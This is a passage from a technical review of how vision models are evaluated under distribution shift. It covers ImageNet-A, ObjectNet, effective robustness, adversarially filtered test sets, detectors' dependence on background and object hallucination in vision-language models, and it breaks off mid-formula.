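Cropping also differs. *DINOv3*'s linear probes use only the central square of each photograph, which is three quarters of a picture with sides in the ratio 4:3. For the zero-shot scores, *Perception Encoder* tests each model with both a central crop and the whole picture squeezed into a square, and reports the better result for each test set. Including the whole picture helps if objects are often off-centre, and taking the higher of two results also raises scores slightly by chance.

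To find out whether training on ImageNet's labels weakens a network, one would have to test the network with and without that training, using the same classes and crops.

#### Models that answer in words

The scores of chat models that accept images also depend on how the question is asked. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested this on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. On a sample of 625 photographs, GPT-4o was right 99.6% of the time when it chose between the correct label and three random ones. When the three wrong labels were easily confused with the correct one, it scored 90.7%, and when it chose among all 1,000 labels, it scored 74.7%.

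They also tested several models on 31,250 photographs in three ways. In the first, the model had to pick a label from the full list, and any other answer counted as wrong. The second was the same, except that software replaced any answer outside the list with the label closest in meaning. In the third, the model named the object freely, and the software again matched its answer to the closest label.

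| Model | Full list | Full list, answers matched | Free answer, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision is 21 points behind InternVL3.5 in the first column and 3 points ahead in the last. Part of the reason is that 27% of its answers weren't on the list, compared with 1% of InternVL3.5's. Such answers could also affect any chat model's score on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, so those scores would need to be interpreted carefully too.

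Scores with similar names can also use different measures. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports 91.25% on ObjectNet for a modified CLIP-type model, which is higher than any score in the first table, but the figure is for "mRecall". The same results include values of almost 97% for ImageNet, while the best classifier that Kisel and colleagues tested, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, had a top-1 accuracy of 90.1%. mRecall and top-1 accuracy are therefore probably not comparable.

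### Effective robustness

A model can do better on ObjectNet simply because it is better at recognising objects in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to account for this. They tested 204 models, of which 78 were ordinary ImageNet classifiers with no special measures to make them robust. For these 78, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on most of the other test sets well. *Effective robustness* is how far a model exceeds that prediction:

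ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of model *f* on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted-test accuracy an ordinary classifier with the same acc₁ would have. Where possible, both tests use the same classes. To estimate β, Taori and colleagues converted each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fitted a straight line. The conversion accounts for the greater difficulty of going from 95% to 97% than from 50% to 52%.

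They give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the shifted test and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. If ordinary classifiers with 80% and 90% accuracy score 66% and 78% on the shifted test, the first model's effective robustness is 75 − 66 = 9 points and the second's is 76 − 78 = −2 points, even though the second is more accurate on both tests.

In 2020, effective robustness was small on test sets such as ObjectNet. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, and their effective robustness was still only about 1 to 2 points. Extra data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23 points.

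Effective robustness can also rise while a model's accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes. On a set of difficult video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their accuracy on the standard test fell even further, which lowered the accuracy predicted for them on the video frames.

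#### A rough value for a newer model

SigLIP-B/16, a small zero-shot model from 2023, scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.7% on ObjectNet. ResNet-152 scores about 78% on ImageNet and 29% on ObjectNet. Using ResNet-152's score as the prediction gives SigLIP-B/16 an effective robustness of

ρ ≈ 70.7 − 29 ≈ 42 points.

This is about 20 times the best values from 2020, but some of the difference comes from how the model was tested. SigLIP-B/16 probably had a shorter class list, as explained above. Its ImageNet score may also understate its ability, because it never learned how ImageNet's labels are assigned.

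Kisel and colleagues had annotators relabel the photographs in 625 of ImageNet's classes. For about 14% of them, the annotators rejected the original label or found no object from any ImageNet class. If they were right, a model that labeled every photograph correctly would score about 86% on the original labels. EVA-02, which had been trained on ImageNet's labels, scored 90.1%, so it must have reproduced some of the wrong ones.

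With the new labels, a larger SigLIP model gained 4.0 points and EVA-02 lost 0.1. Barbu and colleagues found that models gained about one point on ObjectNet for each point they gained on ImageNet, so correcting for the labels would lower the 42 points by only about 4. The effect of the class list is unknown, but it would have to be very large to account for the rest. Newer models have therefore improved on ObjectNet by much more than their ImageNet scores would predict.

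### Why ImageNet-A bends the relation

On ImageNet-A, a single line predicts the scores poorly. Taori and colleagues found a "knee" at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to filter the test set's images. Less accurate classifiers scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while the scores of more accurate ones rose steeply.

Suppose 1,000 photographs range from easy to hard, and each model correctly classifies every photograph up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. If ResNet-50 correctly classifies the easiest 760, the filter keeps the other 240.

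| Accuracy on all 1,000 | Right among the 240 kept | Accuracy on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 76% (ResNet-50) | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 40 | 17% |
| 88% | 120 | 50% |
| 94% | 180 | 75% |

Until its accuracy passes 76%, a model can improve greatly without raising its filtered score. After that, each extra point of accuracy adds about 4.2 points to the filtered score, because the filter has removed about three quarters of the photographs. Progress on the filtered set therefore looks sudden, even though the models in this example differ only in general ability.

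Real models differ in which photographs they misclassify, which makes the bend less sharp. For example, AlexNet is much less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but scored slightly higher on ImageNet-A.

The bend also distorts effective robustness. A single line through the example's points would lie above the models near ResNet-50's 76% and below those at either end. The models near 76% would therefore seem fragile and the most accurate ones robust, even though the models differ only in accuracy. To avoid this, Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on the two sides of ResNet-50.

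### Whether filtered sets treat models fairly

A filtered set also penalises models that make the same mistakes as the filter model. Suppose models A and B each get 200 of the 1,000 photographs wrong. A shares 180 of those errors with the filter model, ResNet-50, and B shares 120.

| Photographs | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| The 240 that ResNet-50 gets wrong | 25% | 50% |
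| The 760 that ResNet-50 gets right | 97% | 89% |

The filtered set makes B look twice as good as A. B makes more errors than A on the photographs that the filter removed, which offsets this advantage, but the score excludes those errors. For example, B might fail on a few airplanes that ResNet-50 recognises by the sky behind them.

Tang and colleagues trained every network with the same settings, and their results may include this kind of effect. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the top five were ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, RegNetX-6400M, ResNet-152 and the transformer Swin-B. On ImageNet-A, Swin-B came first, another Swin transformer came third, and WideResNet-101 dropped out of the top five.

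The transformers may have moved up because they share fewer errors with ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network like the other four. They may also be better at the kinds of photograph in ImageNet-A. The top five models on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs that was not filtered by a model's errors, were all convolutional networks. This fits the first explanation, but noise and blur could also affect transformers more than unusual scenes do.

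#### Evidence from text

Researchers have studied filtering more systematically with text. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, introduced a method called AFLite, which removes examples whose labels are too easy to predict. It works in four steps:

1. A trained network converts each example into a list of features.
2. The method trains many simple linear classifiers on random parts of the data and tests each one on the rest.
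3. Each example receives a score, which is the share of these tests in which a classifier got its label right.
4. The method removes the examples with the highest scores and repeats the process on the rest.

Averaging over many classifiers makes the result depend less on any one classifier's chance errors. But the classifiers all use the same network's features, so that network is still a filter model. Le Bras and colleagues tried the method on a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. After filtering, a strong language model's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, while people still did well.

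In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether such sets are fair. They adapted AFLite to filter test data with each of 18 filter models. Stronger filter models produced harder tests, but the ranking of the tested models could change considerably with the choice of filter. The filtered sets also contained disproportionately many examples on which human annotators disagreed, so comparisons between models depended heavily on questionable labels.

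These experiments used text, so the size of the effect may be different for photographs. It would be easy to repeat them with photographs by filtering the same pool with several classifiers and checking whether the ranking of the other classifiers stays the same. ImageNet-A was filtered with only one kind of model, ResNet-50, which is now so far behind the leading models that its particular errors may matter less when comparing them. But ImageNet-A still can't show where the leading models fail on photographs that ResNet-50 got right.

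### Accuracy on the line

ObjectNet was built without using a model to filter its images, and ordinary classifiers' accuracy on it closely follows a linear trend with their ImageNet accuracy. In Taori and colleagues' fit on the logit scale, ImageNet accuracy explained 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy (*r*² = 0.95).

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same pattern in many other collections. For each, they trained a range of models on data from one source, tested them on that source and on a shifted one, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They transformed the accuracies with a function similar to the logit before fitting a line to each plot. In total, they trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks.

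| Standard test | Shifted test | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite pictures | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects | Changed light and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera traps, networks first trained on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
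| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, giving it more data from the same source or changing its settings moved it along the line relating standard to shifted accuracy, not above it. A higher shifted score therefore often comes from better general recognition. Models on these lines usually still do worse on the shifted test than on the standard one, so a higher score doesn't mean the shift has stopped causing errors.

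The fit is weakest for camera traps, where each new camera has a different background, angle and lighting. Miller and colleagues also found clear exceptions. In one collection of tissue images from different hospitals, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% at a new one.

Models with higher standard accuracy can even be less accurate on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to cause this. Spurious cues can have the same effect.

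Among newer networks, ImageNet accuracy is less predictive of accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. Across the nine networks that *DINOv3* tests with the same linear-probe procedure, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with ImageNet-A accuracy and 0.88 with ObjectNet accuracy. Without the weakest network, Franca, these correlations drop to 0.83 and 0.73. Three of the networks score 87.9% or 88.0% on ImageNet but range from 74.5% to 81.6% on ImageNet-A. Nine networks are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, but a 7.1-point difference on ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs is much too large to be chance.

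#### Subsets where the relation breaks

A strong overall relation can also hide a group of photographs on which better models do worse. In the invented example below, a test has 80 photographs of cows on grass and 20 of cows on beaches.

| Model | Grass (80) | Beach (20) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 right (80%) | 10 right (50%) | 74% |
| B | 72 right (90%) | 8 right (40%) | 80% |
| C | 76 right (95%) | 6 right (30%) | 82% |

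Total accuracy rises from A to C because most of the cows are on grass. On the beach photographs, where the models can't rely on grass, accuracy falls from 50% to 30%. C would seem to be the most robust model if we looked only at total accuracy.

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for such groups with OODSelect, a method that searches a shifted test set for a subset on which models with higher standard accuracy have lower accuracy. The method found such subsets in several widely used collections, and some contained more than half of the shifted test set. The paper also reports that the examples in a subset tend to have something recognisable in common.

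A search like this will always find some photographs on which better models do worse by chance, just as Li's search for the hardest pairing found one that looked harder than it was. The subset is convincing only if the reversal also occurs in models that the search did not use. Even then, like any set chosen by models' errors, it may contain many wrong labels. Finding out whether a spurious cue is responsible still requires looking at the photographs or changing only their backgrounds.

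Li's hardest pairing did not produce such a reversal. The two results don't conflict, because Li chose that pairing for its low average accuracy, while OODSelect is designed to find a broken relation directly.

### What rising scores can mean

#### Test photographs in the training data

Hendrycks and colleagues collected the ImageNet-A photographs from public websites, so a model trained on billions of web images may have seen some of them, along with captions that name the object. Models are less likely to have seen ObjectNet's photographs, because workers took them specifically for the test. Copies may have spread since ObjectNet's release in 2019, but the red borders on the photographs help researchers find them.

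Test photographs that leaked into training data can't explain most of the rise in ImageNet-A accuracy from ResNet-152's 6.1% to PEcore G's 92.6%. If half of the set had been in PEcore G's training data and the model had got all of those photographs right, it would still need to get 85.2% of the others right to reach 92.6% overall. If a tenth had leaked, its accuracy on the rest would be 91.8%. Leakage could, however, easily change which of two leading models ranks first.

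DINOv3's scores of 86.9% and 79.0% support this. The model was trained on images without captions or labels, and its final layer was trained to assign class names using only ImageNet's training photographs. Any test photographs in its training data would therefore have had no labels for it to memorise.

#### Broader training data and larger networks

Of the methods Taori and colleagues tested, only training on more varied data improved robustness on several of their natural test sets. The web images used to train newer models probably include many more chairs on their sides and airplanes near buildings than ImageNet does, so such scenes would be less unusual for those models.

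Videos may help in a similar way, because they often show an object from several sides. *Perception Encoder* describes training an early version of its model further on 17 million videos. When the text came only from the videos' titles and descriptions, accuracy on ObjectNet rose from 85.8% to 87.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed almost the same (83.3% and 83.2%). Seeing more viewpoints could explain the gain, but the videos also added new text and new kinds of scene, and the comparison doesn't separate these from viewpoint.

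Data isn't the only factor, as the smaller versions of DINOv3 show. All of them learned from the largest one.

| Version | Parameters | ImageNet, corrected labels | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 87.0% | 50.9% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 89.3% | 64.1% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 90.2% | 74.8% |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 90.3% | 78.6% |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.4% | 79.0% |

The largest version is 3 points more accurate than the smallest on ImageNet and 28 points more accurate on ObjectNet. The versions come from the same teacher, so differences in the range of scenes the teacher was trained on are unlikely to explain this. A larger network can apparently store more of what unusual views have in common with ordinary ones, but the overall ObjectNet score doesn't show whether the gain comes from rotated objects, dim photographs or cluttered rooms.

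#### Less reliance

Reliance is the difference between two accuracies, and ObjectNet and ImageNet-A each measure only one of them, so a higher score on either test does not by itself show that reliance has fallen. Suppose an older model recognises 80% of objects in their usual surroundings and 60% of the same objects elsewhere, a reliance of 20 points. A newer model that scored 95% and 75% would have the same reliance, while one that scored 95% and 90% would have a reliance of 5 points. Both newer models would score higher than the older one on a test with only unusual surroundings.

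The new models' scores on ImageNet-A and ordinary ImageNet aren't directly comparable. ImageNet-A has only 200 classes, chosen to be easy to tell apart, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes, some of which overlap, and contains many doubtful labels. PEcore G's higher accuracy on ImageNet-A (92.6%, against 85.4% on ImageNet) therefore doesn't show that it classifies strange photographs better than ordinary ones.

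#### How to separate the explanations

Two measurements would distinguish these explanations better than another score on the same photographs. The first would test models on new photographs, staged under ObjectNet's original instructions and kept offline until the test. A model that had memorised the old photographs would do worse on the new ones, provided that people find both sets equally hard.

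The second is to change only an object's background or pose, with a matched control, and compare scenes that are common in the model's training data with scenes that almost never appear there.

| Explanation of a high score | New photographs, same instructions | Changed scene, common in training | Changed scene, rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised test photographs | Large fall | Any result | Any result |
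| Training data that covers unusual scenes | Little change | Small fall | Large fall |
| Less reliance in general | Little change | Small fall | Small fall |

The last two rows are extremes, and a real model will probably fall between them. Broad training data may also teach a model to ignore the background in general. One could test this by training the same network twice on the same number of images, once with the unusual scenes and once without, and then measuring how much each version relies on the background in scenes that neither has seen.

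The second measurement requires searching the training data, which outsiders can't do for models trained on private collections, such as BASIC, CoCa and SigLIP 2. Models trained on public data are easier to study, but counting how often a chair appears on its side in billions of images would require a model that recognises chairs on their sides.

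## Object detectors and vision-language models

Most of the models discussed so far give an image a single label. An *object detector* also locates each object, and a vision-language model such as GPT-5 answers questions about an image in words.

Findings about image classifiers could carry over to object detectors and vision-language models in three ways. The same images could be hard for them. The same factor, such as an unusual background, could cause their failures, perhaps on different images. Or the same way of building a test, such as keeping the images that a model gets wrong, could work for them, whatever causes the failures. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For example, a detector and a classifier might both fail on the same ImageNet-A photograph, the detector because the object is tiny and the classifier because the background misled it.

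### How the tasks differ

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It can miss an object, find it but give it the wrong label, or report an object that isn't there. To decide whether a box is in the right place, researchers divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. This ratio, the *intersection over union*, is 1 for a perfect match, and many tests require at least 0.5. The usual summary score is *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and averages over the classes. All three kinds of error can lower it, so a low mAP doesn't show which errors the detector makes.

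There are two reasons to expect detectors to depend less on the background than classifiers do. Detectors' training data mark where each object is, and a detector shown a teapot on a table can report both objects instead of choosing one.

Vision-language models that answer questions can also use what they have learned from text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested how much this helps by removing the images from two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge with ten options per question, nine models averaged 36% with the images and 24% without them, where guessing would give 10%. On MMBench, which depends more on the images, the averages were 88% and 41%. A model's answer that there is a bat on a baseball field may therefore come from the image or from having learned that baseball fields usually have one.

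### Whether the same images are hard

In the test on rendered objects, YOLOv3 failed far more often on poses that a classifier got wrong than on poses the classifier got right. This is the most direct evidence that detectors and classifiers fail on the same images, although the objects' size may partly explain the difference.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, reused the photographs of ImageNet-A for three tasks: classifying a photograph, marking which pixels belong to the object (*segmentation*), and answering a question about the photograph. The 22 models they tested included CLIP, SigLIP 2 and BLIP-2, which connects an image network to a language model. SigLIP 2 was the most robust overall. BLIP-2 was tested only on segmentation and question answering, and did particularly badly at segmenting ImageNet-A.

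The study also tested versions of CLIP with extra training to withstand tiny, misleading pixel changes. These scored 34.2% when classifying ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that ResNet-50's score also fell slightly after similar training.

The comparison between tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o wrote the questions about ImageNet-A, while the ordinary questions came from an existing collection, so the two sets may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the photographs. For segmentation, the outlines treated as correct came from another model, which may have made mistakes on strange photographs. A better control would use ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, with questions and outlines made in the same way. It would also help to check whether a model answers questions wrongly about the same photographs it misclassifies.

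### Whether the same way of building tests works

#### Natural Adversarial Objects

Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Adversarial Objects*, applied the method behind ImageNet-A to detectors. Their filter model was EfficientDet-D7, trained on COCO's 80 classes. They ran it on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs with boxes for 600 classes, and kept photographs with at least one of two errors:

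- The detector placed a box on an object but gave it the wrong label with more than 80% confidence.
- The detector reported an object with more than 80% confidence where no labelled object matched the box.

They did not select for missed objects because they considered these too common in crowded scenes. This left 43,860 photographs. Five annotators then checked each photograph to confirm that the detector was wrong and that the object was clear, unobstructed and not just a picture of one. Of these photographs, 7,934 (18.1%) passed, and annotators then marked every object in them that belonged to a COCO class.

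The table shows the mAP of five detectors from 2021 or earlier. The last column excludes detections on objects outside COCO's classes, such as a shark that a detector labelled "airplane".

| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Without unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
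| EfficientDet-D7 (the filter model) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

The method finds photographs on which other detectors also do badly. As with ImageNet-A, it puts the filter model at a disadvantage, since the filter model, EfficientDet-D7, scores lower on these photographs than the weaker EfficientDet-D4.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. A third of D7's fall comes from objects for which it had no correct label, and Faster R-CNN's fall disappears when these are left out. The photographs also contain only 1.3 objects from COCO's classes on average, compared with 7.4 in COCO, so the same number of false detections per photograph lowers precision more. A detector that found every real object and invented one more in each photograph would be right in 7.4 of 8.4 detections on COCO (88%), but in only 1.3 of 2.3 on the new photographs (57%). Running the detectors on a random sample of OpenImages,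 annotated in the same way, would have shown how much of the fall comes from the filter.

#### Questions that chatbots failed

People can also do the filtering. For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students in an AI course submitted questions that seemed easy to them but that leading chatbots failed around October 2025. After cleaning, 235 questions remained, about 43 of which combine an image with text and ask for an answer in words. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%.

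A student could submit a question after a single failure, and the same chatbot might have answered correctly on another try, so these scores don't mean that the newer models have overcome two thirds of their predecessors' weaknesses. The set is also too small to rank the two models, because each score has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Many of the questions are about counting or spatial relations, so the results show that selecting questions that a model fails still works on recent models, but they don't show that background or pose causes the failures.

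### Whether the background misleads detectors

#### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of COCO photographs and pasted them into others, a procedure they call *transplanting*. In their main example, they moved an elephant around a photograph of a living room and ran a detector on each version. The detector missed the elephant in some places and labelled it "chair" in another. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

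To measure these effects on other objects, the researchers slid a pasted object across each of 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. At each location, they matched the boxes detected before and after pasting and averaged their overlap. A box that disappeared or changed label counted as zero. They called a location *affected* if this average fell below a threshold.

| Locations included | Affected, threshold 0.5 | Affected, threshold 0.95 |
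|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% |
| All, with labels ignored | 15.9% | 52.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object's box | 6.7% | 22.6% |
| Pasted object covers no other object's box | 4.5% | 9.0% |

Most of the effect comes from covering things up. Missing, misplaced or extra boxes also matter more than wrong labels, since ignoring the labels lowers the first figure by less than five points.

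The last row is the surprising one because the pasted object changes the detection of objects it doesn't touch. The 4.5% figure may be too low, because if a detector finds four objects and then loses one, the average overlap is still 0.75 and the location doesn't count as affected at the lower threshold. At the 0.95 threshold, losing any object counts in a scene with fewer than 20 detected objects, but so do small shifts in the boxes. The share of locations where an untouched object went undetected or changed its label is therefore probably at most about 9%.

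These changes need not mean that the detector was confused by an elephant in a living room. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several other causes:

- Pasting leaves sharp edges that the detector never saw in training.
- Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes and delete those that overlap a more confident one. If the pasted object removes one box, a neighbour that the detector would have deleted can survive and displace another, so the change spreads across the image.
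- The features that a detector uses to label a box also contain information from around the object.

They tested the last explanation on a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 labelled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the bounding box did not change the label. Blacking out the rest of the box as well, so that only the cat remained, changed it to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". This is a single example, but it shows that pixels both inside and outside the box can affect the label.

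The study has no matched control, such as a pasted object of the same size that fits the scene. But similar errors occurred when the researchers copied objects and pasted them elsewhere in the same photographs, so these failures do not require a strange combination of objects. For example, a detector labelled a copied cow's foot a "remote" when it was near a television.

#### Replacing the whole background

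Lau and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the background. They used Mask R-CNN to outline the object detected with the highest confidence in each photograph, then pasted that object onto six backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The detector's confidence in its label changed little on average for both COCO and Natural Adversarial Objects.

They also calculated which pixels contributed to the labels of another detector, EfficientDet-D4, on 1,000 random photographs. For most classes, the majority of the contribution came from inside the bounding box. When they swapped patches within the box until the shape was hard to recognise, EfficientDet-D7's confidence fell only modestly. They concluded that detectors rely too much on local texture and hardly use the background.

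The small change in confidence is good evidence that the detector does not rely strongly on background for clearly visible objects. Cutting and pasting would normally lower confidence, so a small change suggests that neither pasting flaws nor the new background did much harm. But the test used only the detector's most confident object in each photograph, for which a new background is least likely to matter. It also compared confidence between matching boxes, which is a poor way to count objects that the detector stopped finding.

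Using the background can sometimes help a detector. Lau and colleagues point out that a detector could have used the water around a shark to reject the label "airplane".

The camera-trap results fall between those of these two studies, since new locations affected Beery and colleagues' detectors, but less than their classifiers. Together, the three studies suggest that detectors depend less on the background than classifiers do, and that whatever touches or overlaps the object affects detectors more than the type of scene does.

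*ContextShift* (2026) is a larger test of five detectors of different designs. It uses 131,885 altered images made from 4,952 COCO photographs, or about 27 for each photograph. Some changes are geometric, some put the objects on artificial backgrounds, and others use natural backgrounds that range from compatible with the object to incompatible. This range is the most useful part of the design, because a compatible background can serve as the matched control for an incompatible one.

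### Whether unusual scenes mislead vision-language models

In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models whether a particular object was in a photograph. Some of the objects were present but unexpected, such as a train in an office, and others were absent but expected, such as a ball on a baseball field. A model that relies on the scene will miss the train and report a ball that isn't there.

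#### How the questions are built

The photographs come from COCO, whose labels list the objects in each photograph. The test has 1,000 photographs and 2,000 questions, and the correct answer to half of the questions is "yes".

For the "yes" questions, the researchers divided the objects in each photograph by area into a larger half and a smaller half. They gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects, without the photograph, and asked whether one of the smaller objects was also there. If GPT-5 answered no, the object counted as unexpected and could be used in a question.

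For the "no" questions, CLIP found a photograph similar to the first one. It then scored how well this second photograph matched the phrase "an image contains" followed by the name of an absent object. The objects with the highest scores went into the questions. In one example, an oven scored highest.

#### Missed and invented objects

The researchers asked each question in four wordings and averaged the results. They also tested two *open-vocabulary* detectors, which look for any object named in a text prompt. They counted a detection with a confidence of at least 0.25 as a "yes".

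| Model | Missed objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| **Vision-language models** | | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 29.1% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.5% | 15.3% |
| InternVL3-9B | 28.5% | 17.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 18.4% | 31.2% |
| GLM-4v-9B | 61.8% | 8.4% |
| Molmo-7B | 6.9% | 45.6% |
| **Detectors** | | |
| OWLv2 | 36.9% | 18.6% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 8.3% | 44.9% |

(For GPT-5, the paper prints a figure that would mean 11.4% invented objects, but its other results for the model imply 13.4%.)

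The two columns have to be read together, because a model can improve on one by getting worse on the other. Llama-3.2-11B answered "no" to every question, so it never reported an object that was absent but missed every object that was present. Molmo-7B and GLM-4v-9B tend to err in opposite directions. For the detectors, the balance between the two kinds of error also depends on the confidence threshold.

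Models also make mistakes about ordinary objects, so these rates alone don't show that the scene causes the errors. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with randomly chosen objects.

| Model | Missed, random objects | Missed, unexpected objects | Invented, random objects | Invented, expected objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.5% | 28.1% | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.1% | 25.7% | 2.9% | 16.1% |
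| InternVL3-9B | 19.1% | 31.2% | 2.2% | 18.3% |
| Emu3-Chat | 32.8% | 51.3% | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro | 4.5% | 8.4% | 14.5% | 47.0% |

For the four vision-language models, misses became about one and a half times as common, and reports of absent objects four to eight times as common. Grounding DINO also reported far more absent objects when they suited the scene. These results need not contradict the small effect Lau and colleagues found, because they put a clearly visible object on a new background, while ORIC's questions are about objects that are either absent or present but often small.

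Li and colleagues similarly explain the errors by saying that the model's expectations decide the answer when the object provides only weak evidence. Suppose trains appear in one of every 1,001 photographs of offices, so the odds against one are 1,000 to 1. If a blurry shape is 100 times as likely to occur when there is a train as when there isn't, the odds are still 10 to 1 against, and "no" is the sensible answer. If the shape is clear enough to be 100,000 times as likely with a train, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour. Relying on the scene is therefore a mistake only if the model gives it too much weight, and a high rate of missed objects could also mean that the model is poor at extracting visual evidence from the image.

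#### Other differences between the questions

The unexpected objects come from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, so they may be harder to see. In ORIC, 44.8% of them are small by the paper's definition, compared with 27.6% in POPE, an earlier yes-or-no test based on COCO. But size explains only part of the difference in performance. If GPT-5 did as well on each size of object as it does on POPE, ORIC's mix of sizes would lower its success rate on "yes" questions by about 3 points. Within each size, it did 10 to 17 points worse on ORIC than on POPE.

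The "no" questions have a different problem. CLIP may give an object a high score because it looks like something in the photograph. The paper's example is a question about a sheep in a field where there is only a cow. A model that answers "yes" may have mistaken the cow for a sheep, which has little to do with the scene. Choosing objects by CLIP's score also resembles adversarial filtering, since some vision-language models use CLIP's image network and may share its errors.

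In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues kept 50 photographs and their correct answers fixed and changed only the object in the question. Four models got at least 96% of the original questions right but only about 56% to 60% of the new ones. The researchers argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop because the photographs are identical. But a question about a vehicle depends on a different part of the photograph than a question about a baseball bat, and the vehicle may be smaller or more blurred.

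Wrong labels could also make a model appear to invent objects. *DASH* (2025) shows four photographs in POPE where the official answer is "no" although the object is there. ORIC's method could make this worse, because CLIP would give a high score to an oven that is present but unlabelled. The researchers checked 150 of the "no" questions and found three faulty ones, so the true share is unlikely to exceed 6%, less than half of GPT-5's rate of invented objects.

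#### Training on such questions

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 similar questions about other COCO photographs. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. Invented objects fell from 15.3% to 10.2%, but missed objects fell only from 25.5% to 24.1%. Its score on AMBER, another test of invented objects and details, rose by three points, while its score on a test of visual illusions hardly changed. The training therefore seems to have helped the model mainly to recognize when an object is absent.

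### A misleading cue against a matched control

ORIC compares different objects in their original scenes, so it can't vary the cue alone. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) instead edits 100 labelled images so that a cue, such as the scene or text in the image, suggests the wrong answer. It then compares the result with a matched control edit. The difference measures the model's reliance on the cue, as the BG-gap measures a classifier's reliance on the background.

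They then checked whether reliance predicts errors elsewhere. On nine models not used to design the measure, it predicted which ones were misled by stickers on real objects, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Two rankings would correlate this strongly if they were identical except for four swapped pairs of neighbours. With only nine models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.7 to nearly 1. Reliance also predicted which models report absent objects in unedited COCO photographs, and a general tendency to answer "yes" did not fully explain this.

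The second result is the most relevant to background dependence because it connects a controlled edit to errors in ordinary photographs. The sticker result is about text, and a model that is easily misled by text may not be easily misled by scenes.

Mohammad and Younis use the measure to choose between models. Their score, for which lower is better, is

score = error on the labelled images + reliance × shift,

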